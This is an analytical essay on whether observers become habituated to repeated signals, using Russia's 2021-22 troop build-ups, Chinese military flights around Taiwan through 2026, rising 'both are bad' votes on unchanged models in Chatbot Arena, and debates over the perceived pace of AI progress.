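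Estimates for the eve of the invasion range from 169,000 to 190,000. The figures are not strictly comparable, and the apparent fall between November and December probably reflects different counting methods. But the figures suggest that the second build-up was about as large as the first until late January.

### Why Washington and London expected an invasion

American analysts became suspicious because of Zapad, a large exercise that Russia held with Belarus in September 2021. According to Jones, the US Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that it was bigger than the previous year's exercise and had an unusual mix of forces. British officials grew more worried when important units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition.

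In mid-October Biden's advisers briefed him using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. Russia was stockpiling munitions and food where its troops were gathering. The advisers described a plan to attack on several fronts in winter, seize Kyiv within days and replace Zelensky with a government friendly to Moscow. In April the evidence had pointed to a "mere exercise in intimidation", and some people in the administration still thought intimidation was the purpose.

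American officials were less certain what Putin would decide. In December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Putin had not made up his mind, and Biden did not say he was "convinced" that Putin had decided to invade until the week before he did. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could listen to Putin himself, and thought it had more likely intercepted communications from some of the many people who had to learn of his orders.

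Russia also moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border, along with the support units that an invading army needs. By 5 February US officials estimated that Russia had 70% of the forces required for a full-scale invasion. Estonia's foreign intelligence service called the build-up Russia's largest in 30 years. It judged that Russia would be ready from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision.

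The warnings were less accurate about dates. American officials thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, notes that critics mocked the warnings by citing the story of the boy who cried wolf.

### What Kyiv, Paris and Berlin concluded

At a press conference on 28 January 2022, Zelensky said that the situation was no worse than the year before (CNN's *Connect the World*, 2022, through an interpreter). He granted that troop numbers had risen but did not think things were tenser than "at the peak of the exercises" in 2021 (translated in Promote Ukraine's *President of Ukraine calls on world leaders, media not to create panic*). He said that Russia regularly massed troops before peace talks to apply psychological pressure, and that Ukrainian specialists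 had found some of its tents empty. He called the spring 2021 withdrawal "just a show". The same day he told foreign diplomats, "We have been living like this for the last eight years" (President of Ukraine's *Head of State addressed foreign diplomats*, 2022).

He did not rule out an attack, but Ukrainian intelligence expected the main effort to be in Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014. Officials thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion, partly because they considered the terrain there unsuitable for an offensive. When Russia did attack from the north, it outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

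French military intelligence had followed the build-up since Zapad, and its new director later said it had understood the deployment well. Its analysts were unsure when or how an attack would come, and thought Russia would wait for better weather if it attacked at all. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, said the analysts had expected conquering Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. The service changed its mind the evening before the invasion, after receiving intelligence from NATO allies. Its director, Eric Vidaud, lost his post a few weeks later.

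In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service (BND), said that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. Washington was saying something similar, so the two governments differed more over how likely an attack was than over whether Putin had ordered one. On 16 February the BND told the German parliament's defence committee that Russia could attack at any time.

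Accounts of the BND's final judgment before the invasion conflict. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) reports Kahl's claim that the BND was confident two weeks beforehand that a large invasion was coming. But Gustafson and colleagues cite a report that he told the CIA's director immediately before the invasion that there would be none. Kahl arrived in Kyiv on the evening of 23 February and had to leave by road the next day, a 40-hour drive.

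### Did the first build-up dull the response to the second?

Zelensky's remarks are the best evidence of habituation. He judged the second build-up against the peak of the first, and cited years of living with the threat as a reason for calm. But by American estimates he was roughly right about the numbers, since Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine on both occasions. He also kept responding as the force grew. On 19 February 2022, when it was at least 50% larger, he told the Munich Security Conference that the concentration of troops had increased the risks (President of Ukraine's *Ukraine is well aware of what is happening on our borders* (2022)).

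He also had a strong reason to sound calm. Talk of war was driving money out of Ukraine, and some estimates put the cost above $15 billion. He said afterwards that if he had sown chaos, people would have fled and the Russians would have devoured the country. His public comparison with the spring may therefore be weak evidence of what he believed. But the private evidence suggests that his doubts were real. He reportedly told Biden that Russia would not attack Kyiv, and an adviser recalled thinking until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

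Zelensky's wish to avoid panic could also have led him to demand more evidence, even without any earlier false alarm. He told the diplomats that stoking alarm did at least as much economic damage as military action. If a false alarm did as much harm as a missed attack, a leader who put the chance of attack at 20% should have acted only on evidence at least four times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. An attack also kills people, so the required ratio must have been lower, but a false alarm still did far more harm to Kyiv than to Washington.

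Ukraine's expectation of an attack in Donbas is harder to explain as an attempt to calm investors. A senior commander recalled that "we still thought and hoped" that fighting would start from the occupied territory there. After eight years of war in Donbas, officers may have come to see fighting there as the normal form of Russian aggression. Their view of the northern terrain could also explain the expectation, and these two influences probably reinforced each other.

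Exposure to earlier Russian military activity poorly predicts which of the other governments took the second build-up seriously. The United States went on high alert in spring 2021 and saw no invasion follow, but took the second build-up more seriously. Estonia, which borders Russia and has lived beside its exercises for decades, still warned of the threat. France and Germany, much farther away, were surprised by the invasion. Nobody has published what French and German intelligence thought in April 2021, so it is impossible to check whether the first build-up made them harder to convince.

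American officials may have learned more from Crimea in 2014 than from the build-up in spring 2021. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *When Diplomacy Goes to War* (2023), Washington learned from having been slow to sound the alarm over Crimea. That might explain why American officials preferred to risk a false alarm, but Ukraine had suffered far more from the same surprise and did not draw the same lesson.

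### Rival explanations

The difference is partly explained by the better intelligence that the United States and Britain had on Russian intentions. Biden shared some of it with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at the G20 summit in Rome on 30–31 October. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. One German policymaker told Michaels that people took the British and American disclosures "with a pinch of salt" because they did not know the sources. France's late change of mind also suggests that detailed intelligence could persuade doubters.

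But access to intelligence explains Kyiv's judgment less well. By Jones's account, Ukraine had become one of the best sources of intelligence on Russia. The CIA had built 12 secret bases there near the Russian border, and the two countries' services had worked together closely since about 2016. Zelensky also received the American and British warnings. Some people foresaw the invasion without secret intelligence. Michaels examined public statements by selected researchers at German think tanks and universities between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. Because she selected the experts, her study can't show that most experts foresaw the invasion. Several told her that the German government had little interest in discussing the possibility.

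Jones also blames doubts about American credibility after the false intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2003. This would also be a cry-wolf effect, but one about the source of the warning rather than the threat. The distrust may have deepened when predicted invasion dates passed in January and February, but it can't have started then, because European leaders were already sceptical in October. The Iraq failure also can't easily explain doubts in Kyiv, which had chosen to work closely with the CIA.

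All three governments that doubted Russia would invade seem to have thought an invasion would be irrational. German officials told Michaels that they had expected the damage to Russia to deter Moscow, and Zelensky's circle reasoned much as the French did. The French were right that an invasion would do Russia great harm, as US officials privately estimated about 300,000 Russian casualties by August 2023, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Gustafson and colleagues call this kind of assumption mirror-imaging.

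American analysts underestimated Ukraine, which may have helped them predict the invasion. They thought Kyiv could easily fall, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council recalls hearing that the country would last four or five days. Anyone who expected such a quick victory would have found it easier to believe that Putin would attack. The French expected a costly war, which was more accurate but led them to a worse forecast of whether he would invade.

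None of these explanations requires anyone to have got used to Russian troops.

### What the people who warned compared it with

Zelensky and the Americans both compared the second build-up with the first but reached opposite conclusions. Zelensky looked at the number of troops and the level of tension, which in January 2022 were much the same as before, while the Americans looked at the operational plan, the stockpiles and the troops' positions, which had changed. American and British officials also compared what happened after the Zapad exercise with the usual practice of units going home, and compared the force on the border with the one a full invasion would require. The force required did not change as troops accumulated, so an observer who was used to seeing 100,000 troops would still have noticed that Russia was moving towards the total it needed.

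Later accounts may overstate the contrast with April. Jones relies largely on interviews that American officials gave after they had been proved right, and Haines's statement that Putin was considering military action in the spring fits poorly with the idea that the evidence at the time pointed only to intimidation. If Washington already suspected an attack in April, its officials did not have to overcome a belief that Russia was bluffing. They had started out more suspicious than Paris or Berlin, and the new intelligence confirmed their suspicions.

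## China's rising military activity around Taiwan

Russia's second build-up lasted about four months and ended in an invasion. China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory and does not rule out force, has regularly flown aircraft around the island for more than six years. Nobody knows how this will end, so an observer who has stopped worrying about the flights may be right.

Taiwan's defence ministry has published regular reports on Chinese military aircraft since September 2020, so the change has at least been visible. The number of aircraft reported rose steeply up to 2025, then fell by about half in 2026, while China sent more coast guard and other government ships.

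### The two lines

An air defence identification zone (ADIZ) is an area where a government wants to identify every aircraft in time to react. It extends well beyond territorial airspace, which ends 12 nautical miles from the coast, and foreign military aircraft may legally fly in the part beyond that limit. According to Lewis and Brown's *Taiwan ADIZ Violations Database*, the United States drew Taiwan's zone decades ago, and it covers large parts of mainland China. Taiwan's defence ministry therefore counts only aircraft on Taiwan's side of the median line of the Taiwan Strait.

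The median line runs down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) credits it to an American general, Benjamin Davis, in 1955, and reports that Beijing never accepted it but that no Chinese military aircraft crossed it until 1999. CSIS's *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, which dates the line to 1954, counts 564 crossings in 2022, more than 24 times the total known before August of that year.

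Aircraft can enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone without crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait by flying around the line's southern end, as most did before August 2022. Some compilers confuse entering the zone with crossing the line. Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024* says Chinese aircraft crossed the line on 240 days in 2021, when only about two dozen crossings were known in all. The 240 must be days on which aircraft entered the zone.

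### The counts

Each ministry report gives the number of aircraft in the zone. In August 2022, the ministry added a larger total that includes aircraft on China's side of the line.

| Year | Aircraft in the zone | All aircraft reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | Not published |
| 2021 | 972 | Not published |
| 2022 | 1,738 | Published from August |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | About 3,070 | 5,107 |
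| 2025 | 3,764 | 5,709 |
| January–October 2026 | 159 in October | 2,264 |

The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from a report by Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Taipei Times (2026) summarised as showing a nearly 15-fold rise in incursions in five years. The party's figures for 2020 to 2025 are 380, 960, 1,738, 4,734, 5,107 and 5,709, so the party appears to have switched from the first column to the second after 2022. Its figures nearly triple in 2023, when the number of aircraft in the zone fell slightly. That number still rose about tenfold from 2020 to 2025.

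*Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 figure. The 2024 figure is less certain. Taiwan's National Security Bureau gave 3,070, according to *Number of Chinese military aircraft around Taiwan reaches record high* (Ghana News Agency, 2025), but the defence publisher Janes gives 3,615, also citing the ministry.

The ministry also added drones to its reports in September 2022 and balloons in December 2023, then stopped publishing flight paths and aircraft types. In September 2024 it restored the general location of flights, but not aircraft types. Lewis and Brown warn that the reports contain only what the ministry chooses to share.

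Ethan Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counts 2,264 aircraft in 2026 up to the end of October, down from 4,569 in the same months of 2025. 黃 (2026), in *共軍11月4度聯合警巡 投票日未見共機*, counts 317 aircraft in the ministry's reports of 1–29 November, more than in any earlier month of the year.

The ministry reported 165 sightings of Chinese government ships in October 2026. Lin and colleagues put the monthly average for 2024 and 2025 at about 24. The China Coast Guard announced a "regular law-enforcement patrol" east of Taiwan on 31 October.

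### Choosing the year to compare with

October 2026 can look like an escalation or a retreat, depending on the baseline. In that month 159 aircraft entered the zone.

| Baseline | Aircraft in the zone per month | October 2026 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81 | 96% higher |
| January 2022 to April 2024 | 139 | 14% higher |
| May 2024 to December 2025 | 319 | 50% lower |
| September 2026 | 181 | 12% lower |

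News reports often use a recent baseline. On 3 November 2026 the ministry reported 49 aircraft in a day, and ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026) led with this as the highest number of the year. The ministry had counted 130 on a single day the previous December. The article does mention that flights were down by almost half on 2025, but its headline comparison goes back only to January. An observer with an adaptive baseline would likewise find 49 aircraft more striking after a quiet year than after a busy one.

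### What the large exercises left behind

China held six large exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and December 2025.

| Exercise | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | At least four missiles flew over Taiwan, and more than 440 aircraft entered the zone that month | Almost daily flights in the strait, regularly across the median line |
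| Joint Sword, April 2023, after Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor | More than 130 aircraft entered the zone in three days, 19 of them from a carrier | More routine flights north-east, east and south of the island, and more warships |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024, after President Lai Ching-te took office | 82 aircraft entered the zone in two days, and the coast guard drilled near outlying islands | At least 209 aircraft in the zone every month until the end of 2025 |
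| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024, after a speech by Lai | 153 aircraft in one day | Activity stayed high |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | 135 aircraft in two days, and rocket fire at targets resembling a Taiwanese gas terminal | From May to December, about 5% fewer aircraft in the zone than a year earlier |
| Justice Mission-2025, December 2025, after a large US arms sale | 130 aircraft on the first day, and 27 rockets landing off Taiwan | Far fewer flights in 2026 |

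The shift in where Chinese aircraft fly has been more durable than the rise in their number. Even after the total number of aircraft halved, 137 crossed the median line in October 2026, on 16 of 31 days. That is several times as many as in all the years before Pelosi's visit combined.

Other features of the exercises did not become routine. China has not repeated the missile flights over the island in a later exercise. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, the research group for which Connell writes, the live fire in Justice Mission was the closest to Taiwan on record. But China held no large exercise in the following six months. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, notes that this was the first half-year without one since 2022.

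Smaller "joint combat readiness patrols" continued throughout. China carried out five in October 2026, with 14 to 32 aircraft on each patrol day, and these days accounted for almost half of the month's flights.

### The case that China is making the abnormal normal

The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that the flights further "Beijing's goal of normalizing its military presence around the island". In its report, the Democratic Progressive Party similarly accuses China of gradually pushing security boundaries outward. In February 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo of the US Indo-Pacific Command called the manoeuvres rehearsals and said that exercises could soon hide the signs of a real operation. Admiral Tang Hua, then commander of Taiwan's navy, told The Economist in October 2024 that China was using an "anaconda strategy", tightening its hold on the island while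 trying to exhaust the navy and force it into mistakes.

Tang was mostly describing tired crews, but Paparo's warning applies even if nobody is tired or bored, because a signal loses value when it becomes common. Chinese aircraft crossed the median line on 16 of 31 harmless days in October 2026. Even if they were certain to cross on the day before an attack, a crossing would be only about 1.9 times as likely then as on an ordinary day. Before August 2022, when crossings were extremely rare, that ratio could have been in the hundreds.

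An officer who is unconcerned by a crossing today may be reasoning well, since frequent crossings have lowered his sensitivity. Larger formations still give him more information. The ministry reported 20 or more aircraft on seven of the 29 days to 29 November 2026, so the same calculation gives a ratio of up to about 4. A hundred aircraft would give him even more information, though China could explain them by announcing an exercise.

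Describing China's military activity as "routine" also doesn't show that people in Taiwan have stopped minding it. *China's military coercion of Taiwan*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, calls the activity routine and says near-daily flights had become the norm by late 2020, but this only describes how often aircraft fly. Fox News' *China's global aggression check* (2025) reports that Taipei warned the pressure had become routine, without naming an official.

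### Signalling, training and attrition

Much of the activity looks like political signalling. Most of the exercises in the table followed an event that angered Beijing, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute found that the largest incursions before August 2022 also coincided with events concerning Taiwan. In September 2026 the ministry counted 82 aircraft over four days in the week before China announced Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, then 15 over the five days during and just after the visit. Connell thinks this fits a military that applies pressure before high-level diplomacy and stands down during it, but notes that timing is the only evidence of intent.

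Using military flights to show anger is hard to reconcile with using them to lull people before a surprise attack, because a show of anger works only if people notice it. China could do both, with conspicuous exercises to show anger and routine patrols to lull, but then only the patrols would support the normalisation argument.

Training is another explanation. Janes thinks the 2024 rise was likely part of an effort to speed up combat training, and the analyst Tristan Tang gave a similar explanation for 2025 in TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*. Air University's *Less Politics, More Military* reports more flights through the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan, into the western Pacific in January 2025. These fit the training explanation because they are practice for operating east of the island.

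The flights also cost Taiwan money, which would give China a reason to continue them even if nobody in Taiwan ever became less alert. By October 2020, Taiwan's air force and navy had spent more than NT$30 billion, or 8.7% of the defence ministry's budget, on intercepting and monitoring Chinese forces.

The drop in flights in 2026 does not fit a simple account in which China wants Taiwan to regard several hundred a month as normal, because halving them for most of a year would make that number seem less normal. Zhang reports that experts point to better relations with Washington, among other reasons. Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, January 2026 Update*, suggest that Justice Mission may have used up maintenance capacity and that the removal of two top generals may have made commanders cautious. They also warn against reading fewer flights as less pressure, because the number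 of warships held steady.

### Has anyone been dulled?

Taiwan reduced its response most clearly in March 2021, when the ministry stopped sending fighters to meet every Chinese aircraft and began tracking many of them with ground-based missile units instead. This was a deliberate decision rather than habituation, made because Taiwan's ageing aircraft were expensive to maintain and officials believed they were in a war of attrition. The ministry kept watching the Chinese aircraft and later published more about them.

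Taiwanese officials show few signs of having lost interest. In August 2026, when flights were at about half the previous year's level, Taiwan's government warned in its annual review of the Chinese threat that an increasingly unpredictable Beijing was strengthening its control of the nearby air and sea (*Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*, The Straits Times, 2026). In October the secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council published a map of more than 30 Chinese warships in the region and called the threat obvious. Officials have reason to sound alarmed because they need budgets and foreign support, but they were clearly not judging the threat by the number of aircraft alone.

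Evidence about the public is more limited. In a 2024 survey by the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese military think tank, about six in ten people considered a Chinese attack within five years unlikely. That could reflect habituation or a sensible view of the odds. A single survey can't show whether people used to be more worried, and even if they were, the drop in worry would have to be compared with what China was doing at the time.

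Share prices are also a poor test of habituation. Taiwan's main index fell by about 1.6% on the day Pelosi landed in August 2022, but three days later, during the exercise, it closed above its level before her visit. Investors were fairly calm about the first big exercise, so their calm during later ones doesn't show that they got used to them.

The local elections of 28 November 2026 are weak evidence of public indifference to the threat. China flew 30 aircraft on a patrol the day before the vote, and ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta un repunte de la actividad militar china* (2026) reports that China had not been a campaign theme. But mayors don't run the armed forces, and one prominent candidate in Taipei came from a civil defence organisation.

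Neither the Foreign Policy Research Institute nor the party report, as Taipei Times summarises it, offers a poll, a market reaction or a measure of news coverage to show that the public has become less alert, so that claim remains an assertion. It may well be true, and it would be fairly easy to check the coverage by counting stories per hundred aircraft in the same Taiwanese newspapers each year. The count would have to separate crossings of the median line from flights far to the south-west, because editors may be right to give the distant flights less space.

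The quiet months of 2026 allow a better test of habituation. A habituated response should recover at least partly after a pause, so if flights return to their 2025 level, coverage and public concern should jump before fading again. If neither does, people have probably reached a settled judgment about what the flights mean, and only China's later actions will show whether that judgment is correct.

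## Chatbot Arena voters who grew harsher on unchanged AI models

Nobody has published the same people's judgments of the same kind of Chinese flight on two dates. A similar record exists for AI systems, but it covers how good their answers are, not how dangerous the systems are.

Users often complain that an AI assistant has become lazier or "dumber". Sometimes they are right. Researchers compared two 2023 releases of ChatGPT's underlying model, one from March and one from June, and found differences in how they handled several tasks. But people who have got used to better AI might make the same complaint about a model that hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tried to separate the two explanations with more than a million votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

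### Four buttons

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces Chatbot Arena to a collaboration between five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. A visitor types any question, and two AI language models answer it side by side under the names "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't judge a model by its reputation.

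*Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the site's builders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is difficult to get so many different people to apply one grading scale. A vote for A or B is a relative judgment that requires only the two answers on the screen. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, because the voter has to compare the answers with some idea of what a good answer is.

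### Comparing each pair with itself

A product name such as ChatGPT can refer to a different model from one month to the next. But AI companies offer dated versions that they promise not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, and some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Chen and colleagues kept only votes in which both models were fixed in one of these ways, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

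The statistical model compares each pair of models only with itself at other dates, so the stronger models the site kept adding don't affect the comparison. If voters reject both answers from the same pair more often in June than in January, the cause must be the voters, their questions or the way the site and the companies ran the models.

On average, Chatbot Arena voters chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of votes. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

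| | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of the votes with a winner | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The changes in ties and in the stronger model's share are too small to distinguish from zero. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, so the trend mostly describes seven and a half months.

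### Adaptation-level theory

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a theory of the American psychologist Harry Helson, who held that people judge things against an internal reference point that their past experience has set. Helson called this reference point the adaptation level. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of how satisfied people are with payments, gives a simple version:

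judgment = k × (stimulus − adaptation level)

where k is a constant that fits the judgments to whatever scale people are using. According to *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, Helson took the adaptation level to be a weighted geometric mean of earlier stimuli, with weights that depend on how recent they are. A geometric mean averages ratios, so the geometric mean of 50 and 200 grams is 100 grams, not 125. Apart from that, the idea is much like the moving baseline that Americans seem to use for the weather.

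Demšar, Repovš and Štrumbelj (2020), in *bayes4psy*, analyse an experiment that shows the effect. Blindfolded people lifted small canisters and rated them on a nine-step scale from "very very light" (1) to "very very heavy" (9). For ten rounds, one group lifted canisters of 45 to 85 grams and the other lifted canisters of 145 to 185 grams. The experimenter then switched both groups to canisters of 95 to 135 grams without telling them. The first group at first rated these about 8, and the second about 5.8. The gap faded as both groups kept lifting them.

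On this account, an AI answer from early 2023 is like a medium canister. It seemed impressive next to what people had seen before, and the same answer seems worse once they have used better models. Those models can come from any company, because the reference point includes everything of that kind that a person has experienced.

The theory fits the overall trend, but the more specific tests give it less support. The site chooses which models a voter meets, so Chen and colleagues could check whether people were harsher just after seeing a strong one. They weren't, and if anything they were slightly milder. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference point builds up slowly, but the same result would be expected if meeting better models had nothing to do with the rise in harshness.

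The arrival of a new best model had no consistent effect. The share of "both are bad" votes on pairs of unchanged models fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, then rose by 5 points when GPT-4o appeared in May. The average strength of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line over the period, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. The votes show that voters became harsher while AI models as a whole were improving, and Helson's theory offers a plausible reason.

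### Why the ranking held

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. She votes "both are bad" if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise votes for the better answer.

Suppose a voter would rate two answers 5 and 6 out of 10. If her threshold for an acceptable answer is 4, she votes for the second. If it has risen to 7, she votes "both are bad", although she still prefers the second.

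A higher threshold could change the ranking of the models, because it removes comparisons in which both answers are poor from the decisive votes, and the stronger model may win those less often than the others. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat in 2024, which in signal detection terms means that the voters' criterion moved without a change in their sensitivity. The 95% interval for the change in that share runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

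The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. Voters in those months may have become worse at telling the answers apart.

The threshold need not have moved. Voters might have read the answers more closely and found more faults in them, which would lower q_a and q_b instead of raising r. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either case, and say the two can't be told apart from the votes. The flat ranking is perhaps weak evidence against closer reading, because more careful readers should also get better at spotting the stronger answer. But they might find equally many new faults in both answers.

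Absolute ratings can also drift towards leniency. On oDesk, a site for hiring freelancers, average ratings rose by one star over seven years, according to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024). In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The second rating averaged 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that was not statistically significant. People don't automatically judge a thing more harshly when they see it again, so the growing harshness of Arena voters needs a more specific explanation than repetition.

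### Were they the same voters?

Votes may have grown harsher because enthusiasts voted early and sceptics voted later. To check, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 people who voted over a span of at least a month. These people's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. Among the few who met the same pair of models again more than a month later, it rose by 2.30 points a month, but that figure is based on 11,642 votes and is much less precise.

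Having the same voter judge the same model at two dates is close to the best evidence one could ask for, but the voter's question was usually different the second time. Voters are also identified by network address. People in a household or a university can share an address, and one person can have several.

The addresses matter more for the result about newcomers. With each later month of first appearance, voters' first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Chen and colleagues infer that newcomers arrived with higher standards because they had already used better AI elsewhere. But some of these newcomers must have been old voters on a new connection, and experienced voters were harsher. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely than others to reject both answers. Old voters counted as new could therefore account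 for part of the newcomers' harshness.

### Were they the same questions?

The public log contains no questions or answers, so Chen and colleagues couldn't check directly whether people asked harder questions over time. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, says that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh. The log does record each question's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags assigned by a language model. After adjusting for all of these and for conversation length, the trend falls only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. But these factors together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair of models, so they are a crude measure of how hard a question was.

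The most reassuring figure is a rise of 1.30 points a month on easy questions in English that a single answer settled. Harder questions may explain some of the main trend, but probably not most of it.

Companies can also change how they run a fixed model, for example by giving it new instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues checked 40 of the fixed models and found only eight whose answers stayed about the same length. For pairs of those eight, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third smaller than the main estimate.

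On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the data, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. Leaving out that week lowers the trend to 1.56 points a month. Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the estimate ranges from 0.97 to 2.61. The paper is a preprint, and no other team seems to have repeated the analysis, though the log is public.

### Subtracting the drift

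Chen and colleagues had enough votes to track eighteen of the fixed models individually, and seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company watching only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

The remedy is to compare each fixed model with other fixed models over the same period. If rejections rise by ten points over six months in votes involving one company's fixed model, and by nine points in votes on pairs of other fixed models, only one point of the rise is particular to that company's model. Chen and colleagues made this comparison month by month for each of the eighteen models, using only pairs that did not include the model in question as the baseline. After this adjustment, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

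The subtraction works whatever the cause, as long as it affects all the models alike. It would also remove the effects of harder questions or a redesigned website, so its success doesn't show that the voters' standards were responsible.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar correction with much less data. They tuned an AI system to the researchers' first ratings, and its new ideas seemed to score better in the second round. The improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the idea they had scored in both rounds.

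### Much better models, as many rejections

Across all votes, including those on models that could change, voters chose "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. The nearly steady share of "both are bad" votes resembles the constant gap between a steadily rising temperature and a baseline that follows it.

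Voters noticed the progress. The 78% estimate comes from their choices, since they kept preferring newer models to older ones in side-by-side comparisons. Only someone who measured progress by the rejection rate would have missed it. The votes can't show whether people forecast AI progress well, because nobody asked the voters to predict anything.

Later figures suggest that the balance did not last. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Gostev, a member of Arena's staff, reports that voters chose "both are bad" in about 17–20% of contests between the top 25 models before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the first of these, o1, and then to about 9%. Either the models improved faster than voters' standards rose, or the standards stopped rising. Gostev's figures don't follow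 fixed pairs of models, and he warns that users' questions and expectations have changed. Repeating the 2023–24 analysis on fixed pairs from 2025 would show whether voters' standards kept rising.

Also, no one asked the voters how dangerous the models were. If Helson's theory also applies to danger, an ability that alarmed people in 2023 should worry them less after they have seen more powerful systems. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same description of an AI system's abilities every few months and asking each time how much it worries them.

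## Whether people underestimate how fast AI is advancing

The Chatbot Arena votes can't show whether people expected AI to improve as fast as it did. Finding out requires recording people's predictions with dates and comparing them with what happens, which several groups have done for AI.

### Three positions on the pace

Some writers think people overlook AI progress because each gain soon seems ordinary. Deni Ellis Béchard makes this case in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American. A friend told him that people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. People once saw chess as the model of thinking, but it mattered much less in debates about intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine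 from a person by text chat, but the result got little news coverage.

Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people reclassify whatever machines can do as merely mechanical, to keep humans special. This mechanism differs from habituation, which takes time. A person who wants to protect human uniqueness can dismiss chess as mechanical on the night of the match.

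Others think AI has delivered less than people expected. According to Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, grew more pessimistic in 2025 because AI models, unlike people, don't learn on the job. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a report that 95% of organisations had seen no return on their spending on generative AI. It also cites a survey in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, although 86% said they weren't using the tools to their full potential.

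*Summits and Goalposts* (2026) defends people who raise their standards for intelligence after a machine passes a test, as long as they do it honestly. It draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between revisions to a theory that predict new observations and revisions that only account for old ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to fit what had already been observed. By this standard, critics may say that a test showed less than people had hoped if they also describe a better test.

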